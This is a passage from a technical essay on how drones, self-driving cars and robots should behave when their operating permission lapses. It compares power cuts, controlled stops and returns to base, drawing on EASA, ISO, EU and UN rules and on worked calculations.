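This multiplication slightly understates the risk. EASA states the system's failure rate per flight hour, but the calculation should use the chance that the system is already broken when the drone strays. If the system fails at random once in 100 hours on average and the crew checks it after every two hours of flying, it is out of order about 1 per cent of the time, as the formula assumes. With eight hours between checks, the figure is about 4 per cent, and the drone could escape four times as often. EASA asks for one check before the first flight of the day at each site. It also asks that the pilot have a way to detect a failure, which, if it works, would shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed.

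The estimate also depends on keeping the termination system separate from the flight controls. A system triggered from the ground needs its own receiver, frequency band and trigger unit, so that it still works if the ordinary controls fail. An automatic trigger needs its own source of position data. The system may share the drone's battery, because a drone with a dead battery comes down anyway. EASA recommends this method for drones up to three metres across, or larger ones whose speed or impact energy is low enough.

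For a system triggered from the ground, testing involves at least ten activations on the bench, ten after installation and twenty in flight, all without a failure. After any failure, the team must find the cause and start again from the bench. In flight, the team can record the signal to cut power instead of stopping the motors. Drones under 900 grams can usually skip the flight tests.

Forty successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, because a system that failed on 5 per cent of activations would still pass all forty tests about 13 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one activation in 100 fails would take about 300 consecutive successes. EASA partly makes up for this with another test, in which the team triggers the system as many times as it expects to use it over the drone's life, including routine checks. For a drone that flies on 300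 days, that means at least 300 activations, which the team can run in rapid sequence. Testing a flight home as thoroughly would take much longer.

In EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, Azur Drones objected to parts of the proposal, complaining that the agency had offered no evidence of a safety problem in operations that France and Spain already allowed. It wanted the rules to accommodate other designs, such as a stick command that brakes the rotors through the normal control link. That command would not work if the link were lost. EASA replied that it had kept the method prescriptive so that operators could declare compliance without a design review, and that other designs could qualify with different evidence.

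### A standard that avoids stopping on silence

CEN, the European standards body, is also preparing a standard, EN 4709-006, for flight termination on certain classes of drone. It submitted the final draft to a formal vote in April 2026 and planned to publish the standard on 30 August. The earlier public draft, *Aerospace series*, dates from 2023, so the details may have changed.

The 2023 draft requires ten activations of the termination function on the ground and twenty in flight, much like EASA's method. But under the draft, losing the termination function must not by itself trigger termination, which is the opposite of de-energize-to-stop. If the termination receiver breaks on a drone that is otherwise flying normally, the drone keeps flying. Similarly, a drone that loses its satellite position may estimate its movement for a limited time. If it has not recovered a proper position fix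 by then, it must switch off automatic termination.

CEN defines reliability as the probability that termination works when triggered, which excludes accidental activation. A system could therefore be perfectly reliable by this definition and still drop working drones onto the ground. With a lease, accidental activation matters as much as failure to terminate, because every false expiry would cut the power.

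Some receivers used on missile and target-drone ranges end the flight if a continuous monitoring tone from the ground station disappears for a set time. This makes sense on a range because the operators have already cleared people from the area below. That reason doesn't apply to a delivery drone, which crosses streets that its operator doesn't control.

One argument for cutting power automatically is that people hesitate. CEN notes that pilots may trigger termination too late because they are afraid of losing the drone. The draft therefore calls for some drones to have a means of preventing major damage on impact, so that pilots are more willing to act. A timer that cuts power at expiry would avoid this delay, but it would also cut power if the drone were over a playground.

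### What the machine does after the power goes

A five-kilogram multirotor drone whose motors stop at 100 metres can hit the ground with up to about 4,900 joules of energy, although air resistance reduces this. Cutting power ends powered flight within a fraction of a second, but the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Its speed and height when the power is cut determine where it lands and how hard.

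If its power were cut and it had no brakes, a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 15 metres a second could coast for about 900 metres on a level road, assuming typical rolling and air resistance. That is farther than it would travel at that speed during a thirty-second lease. So an immediate power cut limits the energy a machine can add, but without brakes it does not reliably limit how far the machine travels.

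Legged robots need power to balance. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole that toppled from upright would hit the floor at about seven metres a second. A two-legged robot that lost power would probably crumple and hit more slowly, but it might still land on someone, and on a staircase it could keep falling.

Grippers have a similar problem. A suction gripper may drop its load when its pump stops. A gripper held closed by a spring will keep its load, but it could also keep squeezing a trapped hand. Whether a gripper should open or close without power depends on what it is holding, but the designer has to choose one or the other when choosing the spring.

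### Parachutes, brakes and empty ground

Supporters of an immediate power cut can answer many of these objections with extra hardware. A parachute that slows the five-kilogram drone to five metres a second reduces its impact energy in calm air to about 60 joules. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023) covers such equipment separately. According to sUAS News' *What is your Type?* (2023), equipment that meets EASA's requirements lowers an operation's ground risk class by one point. That class runs from 1 to 10 and reflects the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below.

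However, a parachute needs enough height to open, and it drifts. EASA's rules for sizing the buffer allow three seconds for someone to react and for the system to act, then add the distance the drone covers on its way down.

A drone with a cruise speed of 15 metres a second, flying at 100 metres with a 10-metre-a-second tailwind, covers 75 metres in the three seconds before its power is cut. If it then falls freely, it travels about another 113 metres, ignoring air resistance, for a total of about 190 metres. If it instead descends under a parachute at five metres a second, it drifts 200 metres in twenty seconds. EASA adds 10 per cent to this drift, so with the first 75 metres included, the buffer has to be about 295 metres wide. The parachute makes each impact much less dangerous but spreads the possible landing places over a larger area.

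Spring-applied brakes suit robot arms and slow vehicles. Like the relay, the brake depends on a steady current, which holds it open until the current stops and a spring closes it. On an arm, this can keep the joints from sagging under a load. On a car at speed, it could lock the wheels and cause a skid. On a two-legged robot, locked joints would keep the legs from folding, but the robot would still topple if caught in mid-stride.

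Operators can also restrict flights to ground they keep clear of people. A falling drone then endangers mainly itself and any property below. But keeping 190 metres clear on each side of a ten-kilometre route would require closing almost four square kilometres of land. An operator could do that at a test range or a quarry, but not along a suburban delivery route.

False expiries make the problem worse. EASA describes flight termination as an emergency measure for when contingency measures have failed to return the drone to its planned flight path. A drone with an expired lease may still be flying normally. With the illustrative radio link described earlier, a ten-second lease expires falsely 0.49 times an hour. If every expiry cut the power, and each cut counted as a loss of control, the drone's rate of loss of control would be almost fifty times EASA's level II limit.

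EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) also sets an overall target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. At 0.49 power cuts an hour, the drone would meet that target only if fewer than about two cuts in a million killed someone, even if nothing else went wrong. With thirty-second leases and the same link, the limit would be one cut in 3,300. If outages came in clusters, as in the second illustration, the limit would be about one in 140,000.

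For a small warehouse robot moving at 0.3 metres a second, with spring-applied brakes and a load that cannot fall, the same false expiries would cause little more than a delay while a worker checks the robot and restarts it. Cutting power at once suits machines like this one, which can stay upright and hold their load without power and which nobody is likely to run into once they have stopped.

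## The case for a controlled stop on the spot or nearby

A controlled stop keeps a machine's steering, brakes and balance working until the machine is at rest, so it suits machines that would keep moving after an immediate power cut. The car that could coast for about 900 metres without power or brakes can stop in less than 60 metres under gentle braking. A drone can land where it is in about a minute, whereas flying home from five kilometres away at 15 metres a second would take more than five minutes.

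A controlled stop is also tolerable for most causes of a missing renewal. If the issuer refused permission because of a defect, the machine stops within tens of metres. If a hill blocked the signal to a machine with no defect, the machine stops undamaged and can resume work later.

The main objection is that the fault that made the machine lose its permission may also interfere with the stop. Designers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by having a small separate controller do the braking, since braking in a lane takes far less software than driving across a city. They can also add a timer that cuts the power if the machine is still moving after a deadline.

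### Removing the power afterwards, or keeping it

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines two kinds of controlled stop. In stop category 1, the machine uses its power to come to rest, and then the power goes off. In stop category 2, the machine comes to rest and the power stays on.

Category 1 suits machines that need power to stop but not to stay stopped. A motor can brake a heavy spinning drum in seconds, while an unpowered drum might coast for a minute. A car can brake, apply its parking brake and switch off its drive. Boston Dynamics' Spot similarly sits down before its motors lose power.

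Category 2 suits machines that need power to hold their position, such as a hovering drone, a standing two-legged robot or an arm that would sag under its load. It also suits short pauses on a production line, because the machine can resume without a restart. But a motor with power can still move, so designers often add a monitor that cuts the power if the machine leaves its position. IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

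When a lease expires, a category 2 stop is rarely more than a temporary step. A drone that hovers until its battery is empty, for example, eventually loses power in an unplanned way. A category 1 stop ends with the power off, and a timer can ensure that the power is cut. The warehouse robot described earlier, which brakes from 1.2 metres a second in 0.75 seconds, might have its timer set to one second. If its braking software failed, it would roll at most 1.2 metres before the timer cut the power and its spring-applied brakes closed.

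### How a road vehicle brings itself to rest

Road vehicles have the most detailed rules for a controlled stop. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), covers cars and other light vehicles that drive themselves. Together with the European Union's rules, it gives roughly this sequence.

1. An event prevents the driving system from continuing. It may be a failure, or the car may be about to leave its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. In cars that rely on a human as backup, it may also be that person's failure to take over when asked.
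2. The driving system chooses a type of stop that suits the traffic and the car's remaining abilities. In a straight stop (type 1), it brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in the lane. In a road-shoulder stop (type 3), it leaves the lane and stops at the side.
3. The car warns its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
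4. It slows down, while its ordinary collision-avoidance system continues to work in parallel.
5. It reaches a standstill, and a separate function holds it there.

ISO states that the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in a live lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system cannot return to normal driving automatically. If a car followed this rule after its lease expired, a renewal that arrived while it was braking would not cancel the stop.

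The 2024 standard sets detailed requirements only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part, on the road-shoulder stop. The standard also does not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for starting a manoeuvre. The list includes an interrupted radio connection, even a brief interruption in a dead spot, but not withheld permission.

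*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must take into account the braking or steering that still works.

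Neither trigger explicitly covers an expired lease, but the manufacturer defines the operational design domain and could make a valid lease one of the conditions for driving. Expiry would then put the car outside its domain and require it to stop. A lost link alone need not require a stop. Under the EU rules, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre or request a stop but may not drive, so the automated system is still the driver when the car loses contact.

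The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Such a car must go directly to the stopped state if it detects misuse or damage. If it seems to have left its permitted area, perhaps because of a positioning error, it may carry on once it confirms that it is still inside. This is a small allowance for false alarms in a setting where a stop does little harm. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 30 kilometres an hour stops in less than nine metres.

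### The new United Nations regulation

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems with a much wider reach on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

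In certain circumstances, the regulation requires vehicles to reach what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition, but it lets the manufacturer decide how. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, vehicles should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. The guidance gives stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as examples of end states. On this reading, the regulation prescribes no particular end state for a lost link, so cars from two manufacturers could respond quite differently to the same network failure.

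The terminology for remote contact was also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a comment that WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, submitted in April 2026. WMG counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft but found a definition only for remote termination. It asked the UN to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version, and to specify which of them the regulation covers. The distinction matters when a link is lost, because a car can keep driving safely without remote monitoring but may be unable to work out how to proceed if it loses remote assistance in the middle of a difficult junction.

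### Braking hard or braking gently

If a car travelling at speed v brakes at a constant rate a, it stops in a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. From 15 metres per second, it stops in 14 metres and 1.9 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in 56 metres and 7.5 seconds if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

The last column of this table gives the gap a following car needs to avoid a collision if it is travelling at the same speed, its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, and it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

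| Braking rate | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Gap needed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 14 m | 1.9 s | 27 m |
| 4 m/s² | 28 m | 3.8 s | 13 m |
| 2.4 m/s² | 47 m | 6.3 s | 4.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 56 m | 7.5 s | 3.4 m |

The risk from hard braking falls on the people behind. Suppose the following car is one second back, a gap of 15 metres. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the second car hits it at about 12 metres a second, having barely slowed. If the front car brakes at the EU's target of 4 metres per second squared, the second car stops with two metres to spare. But if the second driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the gap needed at that braking rate rises to 28 metres, and the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, even this driver needs only about nine metres.

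Hard braking also endangers standing passengers. When a bus brakes at 8 metres per second squared, they have to resist a horizontal force of about four-fifths of their body weight. For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission limits acceleration in normal driving to 2.4 metres per second squared where no specific traffic rule applies, but accepts that an emergency may justify more.

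Gentle braking moves the risk to people ahead. If someone is standing 30 metres in front of the car, the hard stop ends 16 metres short of them, but a car braking at 2 metres per second squared would still be moving at about 10 metres a second when it reached them. In practice, collision avoidance should detect the person and brake harder, so gentle braking is a reasonable default for a car with working sensors. The argument fails if the issuer withdrew permission because the sensors had stopped recognising pedestrians. In that case, the car should not travel an extra 42 metres, but it cannot distinguish that expiry from one caused by a failed radio.

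The designer can recover the extra 42 metres by shortening the lease by 2.8 seconds, the time the car takes to travel that far at 15 metres a second. A car with a 7.2-second lease that brakes gently stops at the same point as one with a ten-second lease that brakes hard. On the illustrative radio link used earlier, the shorter lease would double the rate of false expiries to about one an hour. The change is worthwhile if two gentle stops do less harm than one hard one. They probably do with close traffic behind, but on an empty road fewer stops would be better.

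On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line ends up off its path by roughly the square of its stopping distance in metres divided by 400. It would be half a metre off after a 14-metre stop, but nearly eight metres off after a 56-metre stop, which would put it in the oncoming lane or off the road. Hard braking therefore has an advantage when a car has lost its steering control, and gentle braking is best combined with an in-lane stop.

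### What reaching the shoulder adds

A car that stops in its lane remains an obstacle. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane and the car stays there for twenty minutes, 200 of them have to stop or steer around it. On the shoulder, it blocks none of them, although it may still be close to fast traffic.

Reaching the shoulder takes more driving than stopping in the lane. If the nearest usable shoulder is 300 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, it needs about 24 seconds to get there and stop gently, compared with 7.5 seconds for a gentle stop in the lane. It therefore drives on an expired lease for about 16 seconds longer. It also has to find a gap in the traffic, watch the area beside and behind it, and check that nobody is standing on the shoulder. A shoulder stop thus relies most heavily on the car's perception and planning, which may be the parts that the issuer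 no longer trusts.

Where the car should stop depends partly on traffic speed. On a motorway, a stationary car in a live lane is so dangerous that 16 more seconds of competent driving are easy to justify. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, drivers behind can usually stop, and the lane change may be the riskier part. A designer could set a maximum distance for each type of road and have the car stop in its lane if it finds no space within that distance. ISO's framework allows a car to change from one type of manoeuvre to another, so a car that starts towards the shoulder does not have to reach it.

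### Stopping without looking

A vehicle can also brake without information about its surroundings, and some designers of remotely driven cars have treated this as an adequate response to a lost link. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that braking this way does not qualify as a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. To minimise risk, the vehicle has to assess its surroundings and choose a path accordingly.

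Three of the team work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and the fourth at Vay, a remote-driving company. They illustrate the problem with an automated car that reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle. The car requests help from a remote operator, who starts to guide it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and nothing on board is designed to bring it to a safe stop there. The car might hit a worker or another vehicle, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

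In an earlier computer simulation, several of the same researchers studied a remotely driven car that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time. The probability of a rear-end collision was high even when the first car braked no harder than a human driver normally would, and they judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. The result agrees with the arithmetic above for drivers who follow closely or react slowly. Both assume the reaction time, so neither shows how real people respond to a driverless car that stops for no visible reason. Some drivers might swerve, and hazard lights might alert others sooner.

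Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only if the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. An onboard system would be dedicated to this manoeuvre. At a construction site, for example, it would only have to find an acceptable way to stop, which should be easier than driving through. Manufacturers now tend to choose operating areas by network coverage, but they don't control the mobile phone masts and can't guarantee a connection. Under the proposal, a lost link would interrupt the journey without making the car unsafe, so the network would no longer need to meet the standards for safety-critical components.

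The drawback is that remote operators could no longer help everywhere an automated car gets stuck. The difficulties that put the construction site outside the car's design limits could also defeat the stopping system. Brettin and colleagues accept this limit, though they suggest further study of exceptions for rescues, natural disasters and war zones. Their proposal also departs from ISO's standard, in which the minimal risk manoeuvre is a function of the driving system itself rather than a separate system. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and it still needs a trial to test its central assumption that a system built only for stopping can cope where the full driving system cannot.

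Another method, which Brettin and colleagues review, keeps a corridor ahead of the car clear for braking. The remote operator drives only as fast as that space allows, so the car can stop blind without hitting anything that was in view. This protects people ahead unless they step into the corridor, but does little for people behind.

The idea of limiting operation to places where a machine can stop acceptably also applies to leases. Before each renewal, an issuer could check that the machine would be able to stop acceptably wherever the new lease might run out. With a ten-second lease and half a second of delay, a car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking gently could stop up to 214 metres past the point of its last renewal. At that speed, a 400-metre tunnel with no shoulder takes 27 seconds to cross, so a ten-second lease could easily expire inside it. The issuer could grant a thirty-second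 lease at the entrance or keep the car out. The longer lease would also let a car that became defective in the tunnel continue to the far end.

### Hovering and landing

A multirotor drone can brake in the air, hover, and land on the ground below. From 15 metres a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 37.5 metres and five seconds. If the drone's motors stopped at a height of 100 metres instead, it would travel about 68 metres forward as it fell, ignoring air resistance. The controlled landing therefore ends closer to where the drone's permission expired. A five-kilogram drone that touches down at two metres a second also has only ten joules of energy, compared with up to 4,900 after the fall. The controlled landing takes longer, however, because descending 100 metres at that speed takes 50 seconds.

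Hovering briefly before landing can prevent some needless landings if the designers let a renewal received during the hover cancel the fallback. In the first illustration, where outage lengths are exponentially distributed, 92 per cent of the outages that outlast a ten-second lease end within the next ten seconds. In the second, where outages cluster behind hills and buildings, only about 32 per cent do. A drone that stops behind a hill may stay out of contact because the hill continues to block the signal.

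Landing straight down without checking what is below has the same flaw as braking blind. The drone may land in a river, on a road or in a playground. Designers can build some choice of landing place into the response, as Wing did with its drones, which aim for trees or fields when they cannot complete a mission. A downward camera could help the drone avoid people, but it would be another component that has to work after the permission expires.

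The drone also needs a position fix. Without one, it can stay level but cannot hold its place against the wind. In a wind of five metres a second, it could drift 250 metres during a 50-second descent, much farther than it would have travelled in a fall. A fixed-wing aircraft such as Zipline's would have to circle or use its parachute instead.

Even a drone with perfect navigation may have to move sideways to find clear ground. At five metres a second, each 100 metres of searching adds 20 seconds of flight on an expired lease. An operator can shorten the search by marking landing sites along the route before the flight. If the sites are 400 metres apart, a drone on the route is never more than 200 metres from one, or 40 seconds at that speed.

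## The case for returning to base

An operator usually knows the takeoff site better than any other landing site. The operator can keep people off it and inspect the drone as soon as it lands, instead of fetching it from a stranger's garden or a riverbank. Returning also takes the drone out of the place where it no longer has permission to be. If the police close the airspace over a football ground, a drone that lands on the pitch is still inside the closed area, while one that flies home is out of it within a minute.

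Returning can also restore contact. By the earlier calculation, a drone with a ten-second lease is at most 157.5 metres past the point of its last renewal when its fallback starts. If a hill has blocked the signal since that renewal, the drone can retrace its route to that point within 10.5 seconds, ignoring wind and turning time. If it hovers or lands behind the hill instead, the signal stays blocked. Gaining height can also help. CANSO's *ANSP Considerations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, guidance from the international body for air traffic control organisations, warns that an aircraft controlled by direct radio may be unable to operate safely below a certain height.

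If a drone returns to its last point of contact and still receives no renewal, a refusal becomes more likely. In the earlier example, 99 of every 100 expiries came from link failures and one from a refusal. Suppose that 90 of those link failures clear when the drones return. Ten drones still have no renewal, and one of them was refused, so the probability of a refusal has risen from 1 to 10 per cent.

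### How a drone flies home

Many drones already return when they lose their radio link, though not when a lease expires. Auterion's *Safety Setup*, the manual for a commercial drone control system, describes the settings for returning after link loss.

1. A timer runs out. The operator chooses how long the drone waits after losing the pilot's control signal and, separately, after losing its data link to the ground station. Under a lease, expiry would start the sequence instead.
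2. If the drone is below a preset height, it climbs to that height.
3. It flies to its home position or to another landing site that the operator has set. Depending on the control system, it takes a straight line or follows a stored route.
4. On arrival, it lands at once, waits in the air for a set time before landing, or stays in the air without landing.
5. It descends at a set rate.
6. After touchdown, a timer disarms the drone, so that the motors cannot start until someone arms it again.

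Some of these settings would be wrong for a lease. A drone that waits over its base without landing has not reached an end state. If the operator turns off automatic disarming, the drone's motors can still start after it lands.

Auterion lets a pilot who regains the control signal cancel the return by switching modes, and carry on flying. With a lease, the designers would have to decide whether a renewal that arrives on the way home also cancels the return. If it did, a drone could lose contact behind a hill, turn back when its lease expired, receive a renewal once it was back in contact, and set off behind the same hill again, until its battery was too low to continue. To avoid this, the issuer could make the first renewal after a return begins valid only for the flight home, then decide separately whether to approve a different route. CANSO similarly expects a remote pilot who regains a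 lost link to ask air traffic control for an amended clearance.

Flying home in a straight line usually takes less energy than retracing a stored route, but the ground below may be less familiar. Suppose a drone has flown three kilometres east and then four kilometres north. Its stored route home is seven kilometres long and takes nearly eight minutes at 15 metres a second in still air. The straight line is five kilometres and takes about five and a half minutes, but it crosses ground that the operator may never have assessed for this flight. It could pass over a school or through closed airspace. Auterion warns that a drone which turns back at its geofence, a virtual boundary it is not supposed to cross, may still breach a geofence on the way home. A stored route avoids most of these problems because the drone flew it a few minutes earlier.

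### How a walking robot retraces its path

When Spot, a legged robot, loses its link to the person driving it, it normally sits down and powers off. In places that people cannot enter, it may then be hard to recover. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes an alternative for such places. Since Spot cannot rise above obstacles and head straight home, it walks back along its recent path to try to regain contact.

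The user sets a maximum displacement, a radius around Spot's position when the return begins. Spot stops at or before the edge of this circle, even if the path continues beyond it. The limit applies to straight-line distance, so Spot may walk much farther than the radius if its path has turns.

The limit can also leave a robot farther from its starting point than when it lost its link, if its path doubles back. Suppose Spot walks 40 metres down one warehouse aisle and 40 metres back up the next, three metres away, and then loses its link. It is three metres from where it started, with shelving in between. With a limit of ten metres, it walks ten metres back down the second aisle and stops. With a limit of 50 metres, it can walk the whole 83 metres back. A larger limit therefore makes recovery more likely, but lets the robot walk farther without supervision. Boston Dynamics advises users to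 set the limit as low as possible.

If Spot is still out of contact when the return finishes, it sits down and powers off where it is, as it normally does after losing its link. AutoReturn is therefore meant to restore contact rather than reach a base, and Spot has no fixed place to stop. If something has blocked the old path, Spot may end up in a worse place than the one it left. If it becomes trapped, it may keep trying until its battery is nearly empty and only then sit down. Each driver must also enable AutoReturn themselves, so if one person enables it and another takes over, Spot will not return automatically for the second person.

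The stop endpoints described earlier, which must check in with Spot within a set time, take priority over AutoReturn. If an endpoint's timeout runs out during a return, the robot sits down and powers off where it is. Boston Dynamics recommends a short timeout, to limit how long the robot moves without an operator's control, but acknowledges that AutoReturn may not work well with a strict one. If the driver's commands and the check-ins shared a radio that failed, a Spot walking at one metre a second with a ten-second timeout could retrace at most ten metres. A return under a lease has the same problem unless the permission to return lasts longer than the permission to work.

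### A route that air traffic controllers know in advance

In shared airspace, other aircraft have to keep clear of a drone that nobody can control. Air traffic controllers can direct them around it only if they know where it will go. A drone that immediately descended from 3,000 metres to land would pass through every height below it, possibly through other traffic. If it follows a route that the controllers already have, they can keep other traffic off that route.

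CANSO gives an example of a lost-link procedure for larger remotely piloted aircraft. The aircraft first waits long enough to rule out a brief interruption, then broadcasts radar code 7400 to tell controllers that it has lost its link. The remote pilot contacts the controllers by another route, probably a landline. Meanwhile, the aircraft keeps its assigned height and heading. After an agreed time, it may fly a holding pattern, and it then goes to its destination, which can be an alternate airfield but in most cases so far has been its base. In rare cases, the aircraft flies into the ground at an uninhabited place chosen beforehand.

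The agreement has to include the timing of each stage. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers nine kilometres in three minutes. If a controller expects it to turn one minute after losing its link and it turns after four, the controller could be wrong about its position by that much. CANSO calls agreement on these times critical. It is needed partly because procedures differ between manufacturers and operators, which *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a George Mason University student project sponsored by the research organisation MITRE, found made the aircraft less predictable for controllers. The project aimed to develop a quick way of comparing proposed procedures from the controllers' point of view.

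Controllers can do little to predict where a drone will come down if they don't know its route. In October 2015, US Army pilots lost control of a hand-held drone over Columbus, Georgia, and told controllers that it was heading southwest and would run out of fuel in 40 minutes. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to make drones crash less dangerously, describes the case. If such a drone flew at 15 metres a second and might turn at any time, it could come down anywhere within 36 kilometres, an area of about 4,000 square kilometres. A three-kilometre return route with 50 metres of clearance on each side covers 0.3 square kilometres.

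This argument is weaker for small delivery drones, which mostly fly below other traffic. It also supports flying to an alternate airfield, which would be just as predictable as the base if the controllers knew about it.

### The energy needed to get home

A drone can return only if its battery holds enough energy, and the wind can matter as much as the distance. Suppose home is three kilometres away and the drone flies at an airspeed of 15 metres a second into a headwind of 5 metres a second. It covers the ground at 10 metres a second, so the return takes 300 seconds. At 400 watts, the flight uses 33.3 watt-hours. If landing takes another 5 watt-hours and the drone keeps 10 in reserve, it needs 48.3 watt-hours when its lease expires.

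In general, if home is at distance D, the airspeed is v, the headwind on the way back is w and the drone uses power P, the energy E in its battery must satisfy

E ≥ PD / (v − w) + landing + reserve

Now suppose that the drone considers accepting another 60-second lease while it is flying away from home with the wind behind it. It covers the ground at 20 metres a second, so by the end of the lease it will be 1,200 metres farther out. The extra minute uses 6.7 watt-hours. The return then takes 420 seconds and uses 46.7 watt-hours. With the same allowances for landing and reserve, the drone needs 68.3 watt-hours before it accepts the lease. For a lease of L seconds flown outward, the condition becomes

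E ≥ P(D + 2vL) / (v − w) + landing + reserve

Every second of outward flight therefore uses 2v / (v − w) seconds of battery life. This is two seconds in still air (one to fly out and one to fly back), three in the example, and six in a wind of 10 metres a second.

A drone with 60 watt-hours left, three kilometres from home, could return if its lease expired now. If it accepted a one-minute renewal and flew outward for the whole minute, it could not get back with its reserve intact. The point of no return is where the remaining energy only just covers the flight home, the landing and the reserve. If returning to base is the fallback, every lease must expire before the drone reaches that point. The drone can enforce this by checking, each time a renewal arrives, whether it could still return with its reserve intact after flying outward for the full renewal period. If it could not, it can accept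 the renewal only for flight towards home.

Long leases reduce a drone's range under this rule. If the drone in the example takes off with 100 watt-hours, its point of no return is 5.1 kilometres from home. With a 60-second lease, it has to stop accepting renewals for outward flight at 3.9 kilometres, because it could travel another 1.2 kilometres before the lease expired. With a ten-second lease, it can accept them until 4.9 kilometres.

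The calculation assumes that the drone has an accurate figure for the wind at the height where it will fly home. If it climbs and meets a headwind of 10 metres a second instead of 5, its ground speed falls to 5 metres a second and the three-kilometre return takes ten minutes. A drone that began with 48.3 watt-hours and reserved 5 of them for landing would come down about a kilometre short, even after using that reserve. The climb also uses energy, about one watt-hour to lift a five-kilogram drone by 70 metres even with perfectly efficient motors.

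Many drones use a simpler rule based on the percentage of charge left. A common setup in Auterion's system gives a warning at one level, starts a return at a second, lower level and lands the drone where it is at a third, lower still. A fixed percentage doesn't adjust for distance. If the drone in the example had a 100 watt-hour battery and started its return at 30 per cent, it would have 30 watt-hours for a trip that needs 48.3.

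A fixed battery threshold can bring a drone down unnecessarily when it is close to home. CHIRP's *The perils of unintentional BVLOS* (2025), a newsletter from a British confidential reporting scheme for aviation, reproduces a report to NASA from a crew inspecting a power line. The pilot finished the inspection with 32 per cent of the battery left, misjudged which way the drone was facing and lost sight of it. At 20 per cent, the drone began to descend, as its settings required. The pilot pressed the return button, but the drone kept descending and hit a tree about 1,700 feet from its take-off point. At 10 metres a second, it could have covered that distance in less than a minute, so it probably had enough charge to get home.

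The low-battery landing in this case overrode the return. Designers therefore have to decide which response takes priority when two conditions occur together, which could easily happen if a lease expired on a long flight. In Auterion's system, if a second failure occurs while the drone is responding to the first, the autopilot ignores the operator's chosen action for the second. Separate code determines what happens, and may hand control to a pilot. After an expiry there may be no pilot in contact, so the operator could predict whether the drone would return only by knowing the priorities in that code.

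### Returns that went wrong

A drone can return exactly as programmed and still go to the wrong place. Drones usually record their home position at take-off, once they have a satellite fix. According to Afman and colleagues, impatient users sometimes take off before the drone has saved that position. If the drone then loses its link or runs low on charge, it heads for an earlier take-off point, which may be several states away.

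Afman and colleagues searched online discussions and concluded that the return setting was the most common cause of drones flying away from their owners. People who post about lost drones are not a representative sample, so this is weak evidence about how often returns fail. In a poll reported by the Wall Street Journal, nearly a third of 774 owners of one popular model had experienced a flyaway, and 122 never got their drone back. The poll gives a better idea of how common flyaways were, but not of what caused them.

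A drone can easily detect a stale home position before take-off by comparing it with its current position, and it can refuse to start its motors until the two match. The energy condition provides a second check. If the stored home is 500 kilometres away, a small drone will not have enough charge to reach it and can land nearby instead. Neither check helps if the drone's measurement of its own position is wrong. An attacker who fakes the satellite signals could lead a returning drone somewhere else and capture it.

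A drone can hit an obstacle as it climbs at the start of a return. On 26 November 2024, a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise on an automated mapping flight at Elmbridge, in Surrey, began to behave erratically. The accident summary that CHIRP reproduces says that the drone did not respond to the pilot's return command and was over a field when it came down. But CHIRP's advisory board inferred from the flight logs that the drone hit something after the pilot pressed the return button, and thinks it probably struck a cable between two pylons as it climbed to its return height. The link had not failed and no lease was involved, but an automatic return would have involved the same climb.

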